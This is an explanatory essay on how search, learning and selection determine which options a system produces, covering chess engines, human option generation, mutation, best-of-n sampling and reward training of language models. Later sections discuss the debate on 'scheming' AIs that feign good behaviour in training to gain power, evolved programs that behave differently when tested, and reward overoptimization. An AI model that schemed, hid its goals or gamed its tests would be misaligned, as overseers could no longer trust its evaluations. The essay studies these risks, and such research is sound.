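In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020, but to score positions, not to choose which moves to examine. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that provably cannot affect its choice, but it also looks less deeply at moves that come late in its ordering and drops some of them without proof.

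An observer can therefore predict what A* will return from the map alone, as long as the estimates are sound. But to predict AlphaZero's move in a position where the best move looks absurd, the observer needs to know what probability the network assigns to that move.

### What comes to people's minds

People generate options selectively too. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that someone deciding what to do does not list standing on their head, buying seven cans of tomatoes or buying eight. People have already partly evaluated the options that come to mind.

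Chess provides early evidence that the first options people consider tend to be good. In 1995 the psychologist Gary Klein and three colleagues showed 16 players of medium or high strength four difficult positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters rated only about one in six of the legal moves as good, compared with roughly two in three of the first moves that players mentioned. Thinking aloud may exaggerate the difference, since players might silently reject a bad move before they speak.

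Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003) found something similar in 85 young handball players. Each player watched video of an attack that stopped when he would have to act. He immediately named the first option that came to mind, then took up to 45 seconds to add others, and finally chose the best. Players chose something other than their first option about four times in ten. Experts rated the first options better, on average, than the final choices. Players who generated fewer options also tended to choose better, so for a reasonably experienced player, searching longer mostly added worse options.

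Neither study shows what makes an option come to mind, which could be the player's judgement of this position or a memory of what has usually worked. Adam Morris and colleagues (2021) separated these two explanations in nine experiments with 3,972 people. Participants first learned that some options were more valuable than others, and later had to think of options for a task in which the earlier values did not matter. Previously valuable options still came to mind more readily. People then chose among the options they had thought of according to what the new task required. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed earlier research in *How we know what not to think* and reached a compatible conclusion, that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

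A person may never think of an option that is usually terrible but happens to be the best one today, even though they would choose it at once if somebody suggested it. An observer predicting what someone will consider should therefore ask what has served that person well in similar situations, as well as what would serve them well now.

In 2020 Adam Bear and colleagues tested whether an ideal affects what comes to mind even when nobody is making a decision. For 40 topics, such as how much television people watch, they collected estimates of the average amount, opinions about the ideal amount, and the first amount that came to mind. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results. For television, the estimated average was 3.4 hours a day, the ideal was 1.6 and the first number was 2.9. The first number was on the same side of the average as the ideal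 for 29 of the 40 topics, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

The first figure that comes to mind leans only partly towards what people think should happen. People thought that about 2% of high-school students should cheat in an exam and that 33% do, and the first figure that came to mind was 19.5%. Yudkowsky's account would fit these results better if he had written that people seldom, rather than never, think of low-ranking options. Estimating a percentage is also very different from deciding what to do in a famine.

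### Immoral options

A different kind of experiment deals with morally repellent options like the one in Yudkowsky's example. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, gave people short stories about someone with a problem and asked whether various solutions were possible. Some solutions were immoral, such as mugging somebody, and others broke the laws of physics, such as turning a hat into a candy bar. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long before answering.

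Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that people who had time to reflect called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, while those who answered quickly called as many as half impossible. Phillips's own summary, TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, gives almost 40% for the quick answers. The pattern was similar but weaker for irrational acts. Children aged three to five are stricter, saying that stealing would take magic about as often as they say this about breaking a physical law.

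The effect seems to be real, since *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) replicated it in a registered report, a type of study whose methods a journal approves before the researchers collect any data. It is less clear what the effect shows about option generation, because the experimenters described the mugging and participants did not have to think of it themselves. A person in a hurry might judge that somebody can't mug a stranger because "can't" often means "mustn't", even if they could have thought of the mugging. Even under time pressure, people accepted at least half of the immoral acts as possible. The result fits the idea that immoral options seldom come to mind, but confirming it would take an experiment in which people generate the options themselves.

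### Stopping at a loss

People planning several steps ahead can also overlook a good option because they abandon a plan halfway through imagining it. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, designed a game to detect this. Each of 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Every move won or lost a fixed amount, and players had to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences.

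A few moves carried a large loss of 140 for the first group of players, 100 for the second and 70 for the third. The largest gain was 140 for every group, and it sometimes came right after a large loss. In the first group, an equally good sequence without large losses was always available, so players could stop considering any sequence that reached one and still do just as well. In the third group, this habit hurt players' results. Losing 70 and then gaining 140 leaves a player 70 ahead, but someone who stops at the loss never counts the gain.

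The researchers couldn't see which sequences a player imagined, so they compared mathematical models of the players' choices. A model in which players looked to the end of every sequence predicted 77% of choices. The best model predicted 91%. It gave each player one probability of giving up on a sequence after a large loss and another of giving up after any other move, and it accounted for players' attraction to boxes where they had won before. The probability of giving up after a large loss was the higher of the two for 40 of the 46 players, and it was no lower in the groups where giving up led to worse results.

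Players weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains of the same size, but including stopping at a loss in the model still improved its predictions after the researchers had allowed for this. Players did not always stop at a loss. When only three moves remained, players in the third group would often go through the loss to reach the gain, but they tended to miss the same three moves when these came at the end of a longer sequence.

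Huys and colleagues call this *pruning*, as chess programmers do. But alpha-beta search drops a line of play only when nothing further along it could change the decision, whereas the players dropped lines whose ends could have changed it. Still, with 256 sequences to consider and little time, a person who dropped nothing without proof might not finish planning.

### What language models produce first

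A language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions. It doesn't list options in a separate stage before it begins a reply, so its first answers are direct evidence of which candidates it tends to generate. Sivaprasad and colleagues put Bear's questions to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They asked ten times each for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind. The first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 topics with usable answers, and they concluded that GPT-4 leans towards the ideal as people do.

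| | People: average | People: ideal | People: first number | GPT-4: average | GPT-4: ideal | GPT-4: first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Calories a day | 2,226 | 1,900 | 1,859 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Percentage of students who cheat in an exam | 33 | 2.2 | 19.5 | 67.3 | 0 | 3.4 |

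The individual answers do not support that conclusion. GPT-4's first number was usually between 2.5 and 6 whatever the question, and 3.7 calories a day is not a plausible ideal. Most of the topics are things people ought to do less of, and most of the averages are above 3, so a small number will usually fall on the ideal side of the average by chance. A program that answered 3 to every question would have scored 26 out of 36, better than GPT-4.

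Their second experiment is much more convincing. They invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, which averaged about 45. In one version, they described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more of it. In another, less was better. When asked for the first number of hours that came to mind, GPT-4 gave an average of 46.7 in the first version and 36.5 in the second. Its answers didn't shift significantly when the list had no grades or random ones. A habit of answering with a favourite number can't explain the difference, because the hours were the same in both versions. The shift was much larger when less was better, and the experiment doesn't show why.

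*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' summary of the final version of this work, reports a lean towards the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models. The lean was stronger in larger models and in those with more *instruction tuning*, which is further training to follow requests helpfully. In one test, GPT-4 played a doctor and tended to recommend shorter recovery times than those it gave as average.

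*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that these models can state how often each answer should appear but fail to produce answers in those proportions, and attributes the failure to the tuning. This complicates the earlier finding about instruction tuning, because a tuned model's answers may bunch together for reasons unrelated to an ideal. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need more tests like glubbing, in which only the ideal changes.

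### Filtering before and after generation

A*, AlphaZero and the handball players all do much of their filtering before a candidate is complete, whereas mutation does no filtering. The experiments with bacteria showed that some mutations arise more often than others, but a mutation does not become more likely because it would help the organism.

The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. They grew separate cultures of *E. coli* from a few cells each, exposed them to a virus that kills the bacterium, and counted the resistant survivors. If the virus caused the resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors, because every cell would have had the same small chance of becoming resistant. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had none and one had 107. The mutations must have occurred at random times while the cultures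 were growing, before the virus was added, and cells that mutated early had more time to multiply.

Evolution discards bad variants only through selection, which acts on real organisms. This is extremely wasteful, because a living thing has to carry each harmful mutation, whereas a person can reject a bad idea in less than a second or never have it. But mutation also produces variants that any sensible designer would have rejected without examining them, and a few of these turn out to be useful.

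Evolution still leaves most of its options untried. Mutation reaches only genomes a few changes away from existing ones, and selection usually removes a harmful variant before a second mutation can turn it into a good one. Most orders in which bacteria could acquire Weinreich's five resistance mutations include a step that does not help. So evolution often stops at a harmful step, as Huys's players stopped at a loss, although evolution does not look ahead. Very large populations are a partial exception, because the second mutation may arise among the few carriers of the first before they die out.

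Some AI systems filter options twice, first when a language model generates many answers and again when the system keeps the one that scores best. The system's choice is therefore limited by which answers the model tends to generate.

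## How far selection overrides what a learning system tends to produce

How much those habits limit the system depends on how many answers it draws. Suppose it draws n answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. If the model produces the best possible answer with probability p on each try, it misses it every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance that the answer appears = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

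| Probability per try | 1 draw | 16 draws | 128 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 15% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.013% | 0.1% |

An answer with a small probability p has a 63% chance of appearing in 1/p draws and a 95% chance in 3/p. An observer should predict from what the model usually writes when there are far fewer than 1/p draws, and can predict from the ranking when there are far more. The best of n answers is on average in the top 1/(n + 1) of what the model produces, which is about 4 bits of optimisation for 16 draws and 10 bits for 1,000. Each further bit doubles the number of draws needed.

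Estimates based on a model's average success rate can overstate how many problems it will solve over repeated tries. Suppose a model solves half its problems one time in ten and the other half one time in a thousand, so it gets about 5% right on a single try. If every problem had a 5% chance, 16 tries would solve 56% of them, but this model solves only 42%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages 1/p over the problems, where p is the chance of solving a problem on one try. The average is 505 in this example. Dividing it by the number of tries per problem gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so 5,050 tries would keep that rate at or below 10%.

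### Reweighting by reward

Drawing thousands of answers to every question is rarely practical, so developers often use the scores to change the model itself. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes answers with a high score, or reward, more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helps to keep its language fluent. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the ideal end point of this training:

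new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The penalty is β times the average logarithm of new probability over old, so β sets its strength. Per unit of probability moved, a small shift from answer B to answer A raises the average reward by the difference between their rewards. It also raises the penalty by β times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A over B have already grown. Training should stop when the two increases are equal, which happens when the odds have grown by a factor of exp(difference in reward ÷ β).

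Suppose the right answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1, and every other answer has a reward of 0. With β at 1, the right answer's weight is 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27, against 0.9 for the rest, so its probability rises to 23%. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is 148 instead of 2.72, and the probability rises to 94%.

| Starting probability | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
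| 0.1 | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula has the same form as the odds for rare mutations, with the starting probability in place of the mutation rate. Frank writes natural selection similarly, as each type's old share multiplied by its relative fitness. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), it makes no difference whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from an automatic check of the answer.

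If the formula is right, no reward can make the trained model give an answer that the starting model never gives, and two answers with the same reward keep their starting odds relative to each other. But the formula describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

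Training can even make the best answer rarer. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and starts at 17%, the second-best earns 0.9 and starts at 60%, and the remaining 23% is spread thinly over many answers that earn 0. The average reward is 0.71. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, pushes each answer up by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.60 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the second-best answer and 0.17 × 0.29 = 0.049 for the best. The second-best answer gains so quickly that the best answer's share falls, although the average reward rises.

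Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. They prove that an answer with a starting probability of at least one in six can fall almost to zero in this way and then take exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty weak enough to allow much improvement also allows the collapse. Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but repeatedly reset it, so that it holds the model near its most recent version instead of the original. In the ideal case, each reset applies the formula again. Five rounds at β = 1 take the 10% answer to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and finally 94%, the same probability that one round at β = 0.2 would give.

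### Does reward training add new abilities?

Developers now routinely train language models by rewarding correct answers to maths problems and programs that pass tests. This clearly makes a model more accurate on its first try. Researchers disagree about whether it also adds abilities, or only makes the model more likely to use solutions that the *base model* (the model before this training) could already find.

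Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They gave each model many tries at a problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths problems, the larger base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In one training run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 tries kept falling.

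Training can make a model more accurate on a single try but reduce the number of problems it solves over many tries. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises that chance to 90% on 40 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 60. With one try per problem, the base model solves 5 problems on average and the trained model solves 36. With ten tries, both solve about 40. With 128, the base model solves nearly all 100, while the trained model still solves only 40.

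The base models might have been guessing, since the benchmarks check only the final number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working for the 25 hardest questions it had solved in one set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could. By contrast, models that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems that their base models could not. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training, as people then practised it, adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

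Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, reported the opposite in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of maths, code, science and logic puzzles, and reset the penalty as they went. The trained model solved some puzzles that its starting model failed however many tries it had, and it improved most where the starting model was weakest. But the training set was so varied that it is hard to tell what produced the new solutions.

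Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, ran a cleaner test. They invented a programming language, based on an old online game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it before. Their starting model solved none of the test problems in 128 tries, and pass-or-fail training didn't help because no answer earned a reward. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching back to pass or fail. For about 450 steps, the model wrote a fully correct program less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole family of problems.

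Failing 128 times on each of 100 problems suggests that the average starting probability of success was below about 1 in 4,000, but doesn't prove that it was zero. The partial credit clearly mattered. Programs that pass a few of the tests are much more common than programs that pass them all, and rewarding partial success makes slightly better programs more common. Weinreich's bacteria likewise had to gain resistance one mutation at a time.

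In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested directly how training depends on how often a model already produces the desired behaviour. They trained models to produce one exact film quotation. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned it after 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, nor did models that had first learned to avoid the quotation. They report that with accurate partial credit, training can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

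This is possible because a language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than storing each answer separately. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a solution needs 20 choices and the base model makes each correctly one time in four. The whole solution then has a probability of about one in a trillion, so it will almost never appear in practice. If training on easier problems raises the chance of making each choice correctly to 90%, the solution appears 12% of the time. *TailSFT* (2026) allows for such a transfer from easier to harder problems, though it says that until that transfer happens, the starting probabilities determine what the model can learn from. Whether the solution was "already in" the base model therefore depends partly on what that phrase means. A sensible test is whether anyone could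 have found the solution in a feasible number of tries.

Other experiments suggest that training mostly changes which of a model's existing methods it uses. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught small models arithmetic with made-up symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others asked for the starting number. The models then had reward training on longer problems, and no new method appeared in any of the runs. Models that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60%, and those that had learned only to work backwards levelled off at about 50%. A model that had learned both methods, and at first picked between them at random, passed 95% because it learned which method suited which problem.

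New combinations of old skills are a borderline case. *OMEGA* (2025) found that rewarding two maths skills separately rarely taught a model to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Training on the combinations themselves works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model trained on linked pairs of problems solved 69% of linked triples, compared with 40% for one trained on the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained to combine given numbers to reach a target also succeeded with arrangements of the calculation that they hadn't seen in training.

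Researchers had not settled the dispute by late 2026. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to tasks in which a model uses tools over several steps, with 14 pairs of models and three benchmarks. Base models usually overtook the trained ones within 128 tries. On a simulated shopping task, training one large model raised the share of problems it always solved from 0% to 26%, and the share it never solved from 12% to 44%. The makers had also trained these models in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues also switched off the trained models' extended reasoning where they could, and gave the base models extra help with formatting.

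Coverage doesn't always fall. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model through its training and found that the share of problems it solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still concluded that training had added no new knowledge, since the base model could already solve nearly everything. But such a high starting score also leaves very little room for a new ability to show up.

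Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the choices that training changes. On 120 competition problems, their base model got 10.0% right on one try and the trained version got 19.3%. They then had the base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

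Making the base model's likely choices even more likely did not consistently improve results on these problems. So training had done more than reinforce those choices, at least here. The trained model made a few choices that the base model would usually have made differently, and each affected everything it wrote afterwards. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

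An observer should expect ordinary pass-or-fail training to yield solutions that the base model already produces occasionally. This prediction is much less reliable when the training is long and varied, or when it gives credit for partial success.

### When the variation is guided

Partial credit works by changing what the model tries next, which natural selection cannot do to mutations. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculated how much difference this makes in a hypothetical population whose environment suddenly changes, leaving one individual in 10,000 with the behaviour that now works best. They counted the generations until the population's loss of growth from outdated behaviour fell to 1% of its initial level.

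In the Darwinian version, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population adapts only if the rare type with the right behaviour spreads. This takes about 145 generations, plus roughly 28 more for each tenfold drop in that type's starting frequency. If nobody starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

In the second version, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed animals do. Each generation closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, so after 22 generations the gap is about a tenth of its original size. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to about 1% of its original value. It hardly matters how rare the right behaviour was at the start.

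The third version, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed, adds a search in each generation. The agent creates variants of its behaviour, each closing a random part of the gap, up to half. It keeps the best variant and then learns as before. Searching with one variant per generation provides most of the gain, cutting the time to 6.2 generations, while ten variants cut it to 3.9.

These figures generously assume that every variant moves in the right direction. Mutations don't do that, and a language model's attempts at an unfamiliar problem may not either. The calculation is best read as an estimate of how much reliable guidance would help. The guidance also has to be towards the right target, because with a faulty evaluator, more search only gets the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner.

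### Solutions that score equally

When options tie, as the delivery van's four fastest routes did, even strong selection leaves the choice open. The reweighting formula implies that tied answers keep their starting odds, but real training shifts those odds. Other researchers had reported in 2025 that random rewards could improve one family of models at maths. Clay and colleagues explain that the answers a model gives most often collect the most reward by chance. This can help if the training problems are all maths and those answers are usually right. They found that random rewards on a broad mix of prompts made the model's output more random and weakened its abilities.

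The same issue arises whenever a neural network learns from examples. A network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so a vast number of weight settings fit the data perfectly, and they can produce different outputs for every new case.

The solution that training finds may depend on how often random weights produce it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*. They treated two networks as the same solution if they gave the same answers on a set of test examples. They then compared how often ordinary training reached each solution with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. They had to estimate this because sampling enough random networks directly would take far too long. The two frequencies agreed closely for several types of network, and the most common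 solutions were simple ones that made few mistakes.

Researchers can do the sampling when the training set is very small. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, set the weights at random, checked whether the network classified every training example correctly, and started again if it didn't. The networks they found by guessing did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. So gradient descent can't be the only reason networks generalise. It does seem to contribute, since Peleg and Hein (2024) found in a similar comparison that making networks wider helped trained networks but not guessed ones.

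Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) then changed the generator, much as biologists had done with bacteria. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* studies networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all without any pattern. Networks with ordinary random weights nevertheless produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Drawing the starting weights from a much wider range weakened this bias. The networks could still fit the training examples, but they were worse at predicting a simple function's answers for the remaining combinations.

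A bias towards simplicity still leaves much of what a system learns undetermined. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second doesn't follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

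Nobody could have used ordinary test scores to tell the copies apart. Someone who knew that BERT often relies on shared words could have predicted that many copies would fail, but not which ones. When solutions score equally well, studying the learning system may show only how likely each kind of result is.

### Counting possible goals

The same reasoning lies behind a dispute about what goals advanced AI systems might develop. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered whether a system might become a "schemer", behaving well in training only because this would help it gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now is the best plan for nearly all of them, whereas a system that is honestly trying to do what its training rewards needs a fairly specific goal. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than don't, so training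 might seem likely to find one that does.

Carlsmith himself put more weight on a looser version of the argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is some reason training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train systems capable of it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same argument would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 128 possible cases. If it has seen the right answers for 100 of them, there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to fill in the other 28, and only one is correct. If all were equally likely, the network would do no better on new cases than a coin toss. Real networks often do far better,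 so the number of solutions of a given kind is a poor guide to how often training finds one. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, answered that they should have counted the programs or weight settings that produce each behaviour. Simple functions then count for much more, because so many settings produce them, and the absurd prediction about generalisation disappears. Mingard's and Chiang's results support this method. But nobody has done the count for goals, and it isn't obvious whether a schemer would be simpler than an honest system. A schemer could have a very simple goal, but it would also have to work out that it is in training and what its trainers want to see.

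The comparison with generalisation has another weakness. We know from tests on new cases that networks generalise, but a successful schemer would do well on those tests too. Good test results are therefore much weaker evidence against scheming than against poor generalisation.

Belrose and Pope seem right that we can learn almost nothing about how likely each goal is by counting the possible goals. This removes one argument for expecting schemers, but it doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, which would need evidence about what training tends to produce. Researchers could look for that evidence by training many copies of a system, as McCoy and colleagues did, and seeing how often each kind appears. They would need a test that a schemer couldn't recognise as a test.

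## When the best-scoring option is one nobody foresaw

Simple computer programs have evolved to pass a test by behaving differently during the test. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in software, kept populations of self-copying programs that could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks. To study how they adapted to frequent mutations, he needed their copying speed to stop improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

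Copying speeds held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. He had wanted to remove every faster mutant, but his rule removed only those that copied faster during the test.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues tell this story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), along with 31 others from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one of the best known, from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures made of jointed blocks that could move over land. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of legs and fell over, and some added a somersault to get further. Falling scored well because it moves a tall body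 a long way. If a 20-metre pole with no working joints topples, its midpoint lands 10 metres horizontally from where it started, which is an average of 1 metre a second over the ten seconds.

Sims wrote the scoring rule himself but didn't foresee what would score well. Someone could still have used the rule to predict, correctly, that the winners would have a high average speed. The mistake was to predict that they would walk, which came from considering only the ways of moving that a person would think of, much as Yudkowsky's tribe considered only the humane ways to save food.

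The generator probably mattered too. Lehman and colleagues note that a loophole is often easier for evolution to reach than the intended solution. Stacking a few blocks into a tall body is simpler than producing limbs that move in the right order to walk. Some other behaviour may have scored higher than falling over for Sims's creatures but been harder for evolution to find.

### Errors in the measure

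A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for what the designer wants. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) discuss two main reasons for this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

One is that selection favours errors as well as quality. Suppose an answer's measured score is its true quality plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve. If we count everything from the average, then

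expected true quality = measured score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is probably only about 1 point better than average, and one that scores 6 points above is probably about 3 points better. Stronger selection widens the gap between score and quality from 1 point to 3, but it still produces a better answer. Errors of this kind therefore make the improvement smaller than the scores suggest, without making stronger selection harmful.

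The other reason is that strong selection can reach options unlike any the designer used to check the proxy. Suppose a scoring model is trained on answers of moderate length, among which the longer ones are usually better. It may then give its highest scores to answers far longer than any in its training data, even though adding words at that length makes an answer worse. True quality can then fall while the measured score keeps rising.

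### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large scoring model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller scoring models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 pairs of answers labelled with the large model's preferences. Finally, they optimised answers for a proxy's score, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the large model.

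As selection became stronger, the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the model's output from where it began. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of each answer's new probability over its old one, which for n draws is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the curve gives:

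| Draws | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, then ran the selection with up to 60,000. The formula still fit, which they call "a true advance prediction". This is a good test because, in an example like the one above, the true score has hardly begun to fall at 1,000 draws.

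For reinforcement learning they replaced the second d with its logarithm:

true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so d is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could select on them harder before quality fell. More training data also helped, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Perhaps most surprisingly, when the model writing the answers had 6 billion weights, it peaked at almost the same d as a version with 1.2 billion, and the gap between measured and true scores was almost the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a proxy more, though only two sizes were compared. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might fail for models able to manipulate the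 proxy deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

Later work has changed the details more than the shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate scoring model. Quality still rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

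Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their model, the most that selection can add to the true score is

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons that people have made, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain. The limit grows very slowly. If every answer is relevant, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

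They tested this with a judge of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. In these experiments, as in Gao's, a scoring model stood in for people, so the curves leave out any difference between what people choose when they compare two answers and what they actually want.

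If quality peaks and then falls, a moderate search can be better than a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for an agent that judges outcomes by a fixed proxy and knows its environment well enough to find the proxy's true maximum. Under the paper's conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, as when an untrained robot falls over. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives useful results.

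The proof applies only where its conditions hold. Under them, almost all outcomes are nearly worthless to people, so maximising an arbitrary goal almost certainly leads to one of these outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting a proxy were benign, and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective.

### Forbidding the best option

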